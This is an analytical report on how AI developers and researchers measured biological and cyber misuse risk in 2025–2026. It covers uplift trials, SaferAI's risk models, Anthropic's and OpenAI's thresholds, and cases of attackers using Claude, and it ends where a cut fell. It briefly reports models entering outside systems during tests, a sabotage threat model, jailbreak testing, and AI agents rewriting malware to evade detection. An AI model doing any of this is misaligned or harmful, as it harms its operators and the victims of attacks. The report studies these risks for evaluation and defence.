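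*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 88% of the same group failed to produce the virus.

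Models already helped novices a great deal on tasks that need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners at a computer on biology benchmarks, including the virology test. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On one set of long-form virology questions, however, beginners with and without access did about equally well.

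The laboratory trial covers only part of the threat. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the rules forbade. The trial also included no trained scientists, who may gain more from the same model because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. METR warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

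### Biology tests at the end of 2026

Results on the virology test are no longer reassuring. In a 2026 pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that the model it was testing outscored all the experts. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August, it treated them as High capability in biology and chemistry and kept the matching safeguards. Another high score on the same questions would hardly change that decision.

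Testers have therefore moved to tasks that are closer to real laboratory work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* combines question-and-answer benchmarks with tests in which the model must design and carry out complex tasks. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* from changes that scientists had made to published procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%, so the test still distinguishes between models. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data.

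These are better tests of whether a model is useful to a working scientist, but a company still has to guess how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of laboratory work by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have a threshold for what would count as concerning uplift on this test. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to see whether the model would come up with new biological threats. They judged it weak at this, which is mildly reassuring, although two people trying one style of prompt could easily miss something.

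Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than any of these. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year to check what the quicker benchmarks mean, and considers a lack of experienced staff a greater obstacle than a lack of money. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed greater uplift as something future studies might find.

After seeing the 2025 results, the second panel predicted that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The panel was assuming slow progress from a low starting point. The first panel had assumed the same about the virology test, so a company would be unwise to base its plans on the new forecasts.

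### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

A month after o3's results on the virology test and a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections. Its policy calls for these protections, the AI Safety Level 3 Standard, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not tell whether the model had reached that point. Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Neither finding showed how much a novice could do with the model in a laboratory.

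Anthropic switched the protections on anyway. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that when the company could not rule out the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution". Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its policy requires the stricter standard unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold, so the decision was less voluntary than it sounds. Such a rule requires evidence of safety before the protections can be left off, which lets the company act without knowing how dangerous the model is.

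The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. Its main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, methods of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because the experts it consulted thought an attacker would need help over a long period and many exchanges. In the later trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which gives some support to this view of how people would use a model.

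Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company loosened the security standard on 14 May by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

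By acting early, Anthropic gained practice with the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Through a reward scheme for outsiders and other adversarial testing, it found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and identified fixes for them. It also avoided waiting for better evidence from Hong and colleagues, who did not publish their results until February 2026. If the trial had found a large effect, a company that had waited would have offered an unprotected model for those nine months.

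The classifiers needed what Anthropic called moderate extra computing, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Biologists were most likely to run into this, so Anthropic set up an exemption process for vetted organisations.

The trial suggests that the danger in 2025 was smaller than Anthropic had feared. Participants who could use AI models, including Claude Opus 4 without its safety filters, completed the core tasks no more often than those who couldn't. But the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic's decision looks defensible given both what it knew in May and what the trial found later.

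The first forecasting survey gives a rough idea of how much such safeguards might help. The median expert thought that if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, protections against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders would together cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If such an event killed 100,000 people, that would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year. Even a tenth of that reduction would probably justify some extra computing and a few wrongly blocked questions. But the estimate depends on AI companies in general protecting their models, and Anthropic could protect only its own.

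## SaferAI's models that turn benchmark scores into expected damage

The first panel of virology forecasters had to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic from a test score in one step, and the weak point in their reasoning showed up only when a laboratory trial tested it. SaferAI splits this kind of judgement into small parts and asks experts about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from a benchmark score and produces an estimate of yearly damage. A company can compare that estimate with the cost of a safeguard. It can't do this with a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do but not how much harm follows.

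SaferAI takes nuclear safety as its precedent. In 1975 American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, and in 1979 they partly rejected it after heavy criticism. But the study had found that events that looked minor contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with events of that kind. SaferAI writes in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online summary of its work, that it hopes its own first estimates will be useful in the same way even if they turn out to be wrong.

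### From a scenario to a set of numbers

The method has six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method. Existing classifications give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the researchers keep a few, favouring those that are plausible, have often happened before, and seem likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success splits further into stages, all of which the attacker must complete.
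3. Estimate each quantity as it would be without AI, using past incidents and published statistics. A specialist checks the values.
4. Pick a benchmark as the indicator for each quantity, and put its tasks in order of difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

To test the check in step 3, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer took part.

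Splitting a question into narrower ones makes each easier to answer but can lose information. When experts estimate whether a state's hackers would get into a network, they can consider every route they know of. If they are asked about only three particular routes, their estimates leave out any others.

### The IDEA protocol

For step 5, SaferAI uses a variant of the Delphi method from the MIT survey. Its name, IDEA, stands for four steps:

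- *Investigate*: each expert studies the question alone and makes a first estimate.
- *Discuss*: the experts compare their estimates and reasons.
- *Estimate*: each expert answers again alone, and may change the first answer.
- *Aggregate*: the organisers combine the second set of answers.

In SaferAI's study, superforecasters ran the experts' online discussion. An open discussion brings back some of the social pressure that anonymity reduced in the MIT survey.

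In a typical question, an expert estimates how likely a criminal group is to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware if it has full access to an AI. The question specifies the hardest benchmark task that the AI can solve more than nine times in ten. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies between those two. The protocol uses this format to reduce overconfidence.

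### An invented example

Suppose 100 criminals each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 500 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million in damage a year. Experts then expect that an AI that solves a benchmark up to some level would raise attempts to seven per attacker a year and the success rate to 4%.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss per success | Yearly damage |
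|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5 | 2% | $2 million | $20 million |
| With AI, best guess | 100 | 7 | 4% | $2 million | $56 million |
| With AI, lowest success rate | 100 | 7 | 2% | $2 million | $28 million |
| With AI, highest success rate | 100 | 7 | 8% | $2 million | $112 million |

The best guess is that damage grows by a factor of 2.8, because more attempts multiply it by 1.4 and a higher success rate multiplies it by 2. SaferAI divides the increase between these two causes by comparing logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Since ln 1.4 is 0.34 and ln 2 is 0.69, the extra attempts account for about a third of the increase and the higher success rate for about two-thirds.

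The success rate also contributes most of the uncertainty. If it could be from 2% to 8%, the total ranges from $28 million to $112 million. If only the number of attempts were uncertain, from six to eight, the total would range from $48 million to $64 million.

A real scenario has many uncertain quantities, so a computer draws a random value for each one from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the damage is to exceed any given amount. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, so it never combines one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

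Simulation also avoids an error that comes from multiplying best guesses. Suppose an expert's best guess for the average loss is $2 million, but the range runs from $1 million to $9 million. For open-ended quantities like this one, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. The mean here is (1 + 4 × 2 + 9) / 6, or $3 million. With the other figures unchanged, expected damage is $84 million instead of $56 million.

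### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers from 1, for amateurs, to 5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Attacker level | Attack | Expected damage with the best AI of late 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud against businesses | Higher, by the largest factor |
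| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small business | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large business | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
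| 5 | State espionage | Lower |

The researchers looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best results in late 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The researchers also modelled a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the expected damage was higher still.

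SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only one scenario, ransomware against a small business. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, give a range and a rationale for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The experts disagreed far more about open-ended numbers, such as how many attackers there would be, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

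The stages of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. In their summary, Murray and colleagues say AI helped most with getting into the network, running malicious code, and doing the final damage. Their detailed results add two more stages, moving from machine to machine and gaining higher permissions. The pattern varied a good deal between scenarios, and in some of them AI made attackers less likely to get into the network.

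The results from the human experts are easier to interpret. In the small-business scenario, late-2025 AI raised attackers' success mostly by helping them gain higher permissions, and helped little with moving between machines. Gaining permissions had been the harder of the two steps without AI, but AI made it the easier one. Defenders could use this to decide where to add protection, and testers could use it to decide which skill to watch.

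### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts and prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI had both human experts and a language model make estimates for the small-business scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of open-ended numbers were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, two estimates that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the language model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

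The procedure may also partly explain the two falls in the table. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. A wide, lopsided range has a mean well above the best guess, as in the $3 million example, so narrowing it lowers expected damage even if the best guess stays the same. The falls therefore don't show that AI has made state espionage less harmful.

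Lorenz and Fritz (the latter also a co-author of SaferAI's cyber study) report more favourable evidence in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). They asked panels of language models to predict how well AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks, and the two leading models were off by about five percentage points on average. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the models lost most of their accuracy, so the models were using the evidence. But predicting a score from other scores is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

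When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with their own panels, the answers agreed with the human experts' on most quantities and diverged most on open-ended counts. They traced one gap to an ambiguous question, and the gap closed after they reworded the question. Reconvening a human panel to answer the new wording would have been slow and expensive.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn of "epistemic circularity" when one language model is used to estimate the risks of another, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report with several SaferAI co-authors. The estimating model may well miss a blind spot that it shares with the model being assessed. They recommend keeping human experts involved.

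### Attackers and defenders who adapt

SaferAI's risk models assume that defences stay the same while AI improves. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The models also don't link the number of attackers to the success rate, although more people would presumably try an attack that usually works.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, whom SaferAI's researchers address as Fabien, thought these omissions could matter more than anything in the model. Attacks might increase sharply once they became very profitable, and companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences. In the invented example, if greater success attracted another 100 attackers, damage would double from $56 million to $112 million. If better defences instead brought the success rate back down to 2%, damage would halve to $28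 million. Together, these two possible reactions make the total as uncertain as the experts' whole range for the success rate does. The commenter would prefer to describe a new AI model to experts and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly, since they can take such reactions into account.

SaferAI's researchers agreed that the static design is probably the biggest drawback for now. They could model correlations between the quantities, but experts would have to estimate those correlations, and poor estimates might cancel the benefit. They doubted that asking experts directly for the total would work better, because each expert might picture a different scenario. A single total also wouldn't show which part of an attack to defend against.

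They added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and SaferAI has made that choice for them.

The commenter is right that agreement on the parts doesn't make the total accurate. But the virology forecasts are evidence for splitting the question, because the experts made errors in opposite directions that a single final figure would have hidden. SaferAI would like to try both approaches and use the direct answers to correct the detailed ones, but it hasn't had the time or the money to pay the experts.

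SaferAI had not yet checked its figures against real incidents when it published its summary. One prediction is specific enough to test. Once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group that both steals and encrypts data should carry out substantially more attacks, enough for security firms to notice. If this increase doesn't happen, that will be evidence against SaferAI's risk model, although better defences could also explain it.

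### Which test to build next

To get around the circular problem, SaferAI uses a benchmark to measure what AI models can do and expert judgement to estimate how much that helps someone cause harm. It can then estimate the expected damage before anyone has run a trial with real people, though it still needs a benchmark.

That is a serious limitation outside cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) looked for biological tests that meet SaferAI's criteria for an indicator. The closest it found were Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps experts, but these are not standardised and outsiders cannot repeat them. Even within cybersecurity, phishing showed the largest increase although neither of SaferAI's benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people. The language model had to use puzzles and software flaws to infer how well an AI would write a convincing email.

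Where a benchmark does exist, the method can help choose the next one. Suppose the 4% success rate in the example comes from two stages, each with a 20% chance of success. If experts put the first stage between 18% and 22%, total damage runs from about $50 million to $62 million. If they put the second between 10% and 40%, the damage runs from $28 million to $112 million. A test of the second stage would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than a test of the first.

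SaferAI's real results were less clear. Across the nine scenarios, no single quantity accounted for most of the uncertainty. But in the small-business scenario, expected damage responded more to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. This is some reason to build more tests from real software, although BountyBench's tasks were also harder.

Testing the largest uncertainty next isn't always best either, because the value of a test depends on the decision about a safeguard, as with hazards A and B. If a safeguard that stopped all the attacks in the example cost $20 million a year, it would be worth buying even at the lowest estimate of $28 million, so the test wouldn't change the decision.

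The method also covers only scenarios that someone has written down. SaferAI kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so it judged uplift informally before estimating it formally. A completely new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any uplift, so experts would have to supply absolute numbers without historical data. For such reasons, participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current risk models give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help to compare defences, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe.

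Rare disasters are likely to rank too low because SaferAI asks experts about average damage. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events do most of the harm. A yearly total also doesn't show whether the damage came from many small crimes or one enormous attack. In the worst case of the invented example, 56 attacks together do $112 million of damage, but none comes close to California's threshold of $1 billion for a single incident. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that companies' safety policies usually focus on single large events too, although the EU's Code could also cover many smaller attacks.

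A similar study, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, did not need a benchmark. John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite methods of breaking into software. That assumption roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that a worm (a program that spreads by itself) would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and it raised the expected yearly damage from such worms two- to fivefold. Halstead and Righetti concluded that AI companies should test for this capability.

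They therefore estimated the harm before recommending the test, an order that the circular argument seems to rule out. The survey was a small pilot, and it asked experts about a capability that might never have appeared. But when a hazard has no benchmark, a question like this gives a company some basis for deciding whether to build one.

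## Cyberattack capability: ranked differently by Anthropic and OpenAI

Halstead and Righetti's survey gave AI companies a reason to test whether models could help people break into software. OpenAI had tracked that hazard since 2023, but Anthropic dropped it from its main safety policy in February 2026. Within six months, each company had held back a model largely because of its hacking ability.

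| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | | Tracks cybersecurity |
| Spring 2025 | Studies cyber operations without setting a threshold | Sets High and Critical thresholds |
| February 2026 | Removes cyber operations from its policy | Treats a model as High for the first time |
| April 2026 | Withholds Mythos Preview from the public | |
| June 2026 | Asks governments to require tests for cyberattack | |
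| August 2026 | Publishes a risk report with no cyber rating | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| September 2026 | | Rates Astra Critical |

### How Anthropic chose its priorities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first of a series in which the company assesses the danger from all its models together. It covers four hazards, and an appendix gives the criteria for choosing them:

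1. *Expected damage*: the potential damage is high, and so is its likelihood.
2. *Role of AI*: AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions.
3. *History*: the scenario survives a "sanity check" against similar events in the past. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
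4. *Other factors*: work on this threat may prepare the company for other priority threats, and the threat may be hard to spot early and respond to, which strengthens the case for prevention.

Anthropic can give priority to a hazard that has no good test, because measurability is not on the list. The company sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. It argues that concentrating on a few risks produces sturdier safeguards than spreading its effort over many, and that some of these safeguards carry over to other risks.

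The first of the four hazards is known kinds of chemical and biological weapons held by individuals or small groups. The second is new kinds, made by better-resourced teams, that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third is sabotage, in which a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it. The fourth is automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power, or to let models with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe.

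Sabotage was the hardest of these threats to compare with the others because most of its harm comes from making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasoned that if sabotage raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. For example, raising the chance from 2% to 3% would add half as much expected harm as the original 2% chance carried. Anthropic also expected work on sabotage to give it early practice with problems that would recur in other priority threats.

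The appendix lists cyberattack as a subject for the Threat Intelligence team, which monitors how people misuse Anthropic's models. Anthropic does not explain which criterion cyberattack failed. AI plainly has a role in hacking, so the failed criteria were probably expected damage and history. The exclusion mainly covers people who use a model to attack others, because the sabotage scenario already includes a model that plants or exploits security flaws in the organisation it works for.

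### Cyber operations in Anthropic's policy

The *Risk Report* carries out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and an earlier version of that policy gave cyberattack more attention. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research and put one further capability, cyber operations, under "ongoing assessment". Anthropic used the term to mean the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack through software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

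Anthropic did not set a threshold because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or what safeguards to attach to it. It also thought stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same skills. In the meantime, it planned to consult experts, consider giving different users different levels of access, and test models "either pre- or post-deployment". A promise to test after release is weak, because attackers could be using a model before anyone had tested it.

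Anthropic therefore treated cyber operations much as OpenAI treated its Research Categories, studying them without setting a threshold. Persuasion ranked lower still, and Anthropic said in a footnote that it did not understand persuasion well enough to include it. The company based these choices on commissioned research, discussions with specialists, and input from expert forecasters and other AI companies, but did not give their estimates.

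Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritised most. The new thresholds covered the same four hazards as the *Risk Report* and no longer included cyber operations or nuclear and radiological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the company did not explain the removals. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe.

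Anthropic's severity scale makes that plausible. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is much lower. A long blackout caused by hackers that killed 5,000 people would count as severe on OpenAI's scale but perhaps not as catastrophic on Anthropic's.

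In June 2026 Anthropic gave governments a different list of risks from the one in its own policy. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes requiring developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic described these as risks whose harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by AI in the near term. The two lists do not contradict each other, because the proposal defines catastrophe in line with California's law, which sets a much lower bar than Anthropic's policy.

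However, Anthropic also proposed that developers publish an overall assessment of each of the four risks at least every six months. Its own next report, in August, had no chapter on cyberattack and no rating for it, even though Anthropic had updated its policy again in July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is.

The blog also found that offensive hacking accounted for more of the changes in the report than anything else. In 2026, models from several companies entered outside systems during tests, and Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of one such episode. In practice, Anthropic also grouped hacking with biology when defending against *distillation*, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. It counted a distillation attack as successful only if the copy improved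 on tests it considered high-risk, which covered coding, biology and cyberattack.

### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on a model called Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, six weeks after the company removed cyber operations from its policy. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, describes the model as able to find and exploit flaws at a level "approaching the most skilled human researchers".

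Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It studied the model's hacking abilities through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, so that it could design safeguards before attackers had access to anything similar. It handled a later model, Mythos 5, similarly. In August, Mythos 5 was still available only by invitation, while the public could use Fable 5, which has the same weights but has classifiers that block more requests. Anthropic had suggested this kind of tiered access in version 2.2 of its policy, and adopted it after removing the passage from the policy.

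The restrictions had at least one gap. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the gap the same day. The blogger also considers freely available models such as GLM 5.3 equally capable. If so, restricting one company's model gives defenders some time but does not keep the capability from attackers.

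The worst case could also be more serious than any past break-in. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its supposed sender. If an attacker used a model to find a weakness in a widely used signature scheme, many systems could become vulnerable at once.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI wrote its thresholds before any of its models came near them. OpenAI rates a model High if it can develop working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The company planned as though each new model could reach this level, and first treated a model as High in February 2026.

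A model is Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent.

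Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests Astra's delay may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Astra's test results were only part of the cause. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

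Further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra was Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write exploits for known flaws, but the score was hard to interpret because Astra's training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

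Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the sandbox (the closed-off area meant to contain harmful code) and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

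The results are strong evidence of skill, but the rating still required judgement because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples from the expert tests are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. Rating a model too high also does less harm than rating it too low, since it mainly causes delay.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate classifiers and monitoring have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI would give the most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)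 reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### How attackers used Claude

Tests like these show what a model can do for a skilled tester, while Anthropic's records of misuse come closer to showing what AI adds for real attackers. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact.

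The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The accounts may also not be typical, because the researchers chose ones with enough detail to classify. They add the parts of the risk score instead of multiplying them, so an account used to build working malware still scores points if it had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and does not predict damage.

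Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. Most attackers used Claude to prepare, and 69% had it help develop tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, a step where SaferAI's experts also expected little help from AI. Those 54 had the highest average risk of any group the researchers identified by technique.

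The most dangerous attacker in the study, with the maximum score of 100, was a suspected state-sponsored group that had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic exposed it in November 2025. The group stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to do next. The number of techniques it used was not unusual.

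Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working had since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic describes an activist using stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy, each of whom kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

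In one case, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Their AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, a criminal broke into a software company and stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

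These are serious crimes, but the harm consists of espionage, theft and extortion. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums them up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". CyberScoop concludes from the same evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Both can be right, since an old kind of attack becomes more dangerous when many more people can carry it out.

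Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it had no comparison group without AI, so the cases are better evidence of how attackers work than of how much total damage has grown. None of the hacking involved Mythos or Fable, possibly because the restrictions and classifiers worked, so the cases provide little evidence about what attackers could do with the strongest models.

### The check against history

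Cyberattacks have been common for decades, and none has come close to destabilising the world. Cyberattack therefore scores low on the historical criterion in Anthropic's scale, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern.

Past damage from cyberattacks depended on who was able to attack as well as on how vulnerable the targets were. The most capable hackers have mostly worked for states, which have reasons for restraint, such as fear of retaliation. An extortionist or a lone activist with the same skills may have less to lose. If AI makes those skills widely available, low damage in the past is weak evidence of low damage in the future.

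Dropping the check would still be a mistake, because people can invent a route to catastrophe for almost any capability, and a story about something that has never happened is hard to refute. For example, a model that writes persuasive messages might start riots, which might bring down a government, which might lead to a war. If a company accepted every such chain, its list of priorities would soon be too long to be useful.

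Anthropic already relies on the exception for the hazards it did choose. Biological attacks by small groups have been rare, so known kinds of weapons pass the check only if AI changes who can make them. New weapons more destructive than COVID-19 have no precedent, and Anthropic calls that threat model "inherently uncertain". Catastrophic sabotage by an AI model has no precedent either. A lack of catastrophic precedents therefore doesn't distinguish cyberattacks from these hazards.

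A stricter way to use the exception would be to identify the obstacle that kept past damage low and look for evidence that AI removes it. One obstacle for a novice making a biological weapon is laboratory skill, and in the trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 did not measurably raise the number who completed the core tasks. The obstacle to cyberattacks is also skill, and Anthropic has records of real attackers getting past it. Anthropic exposed the first largely autonomous campaign three months before it removed cyber operations from its policy. The evidence that AI was changing who could attack was therefore arguably better for hacking than for biology, although a controlled trial is more reliable than a set of selected cases.

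Attackers' limited skill has kept down the damage from hacking, but so has victims' ability to recover. Victims can often disconnect machines, restore backups and repair the flaw, whereas nobody can recall a biological virus that has begun to spread between people. The Russian group's self-repairing malware makes detection harder, but none of the 2026 cases shows that AI stops victims from recovering.

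### Whether Anthropic misranked cyberattack

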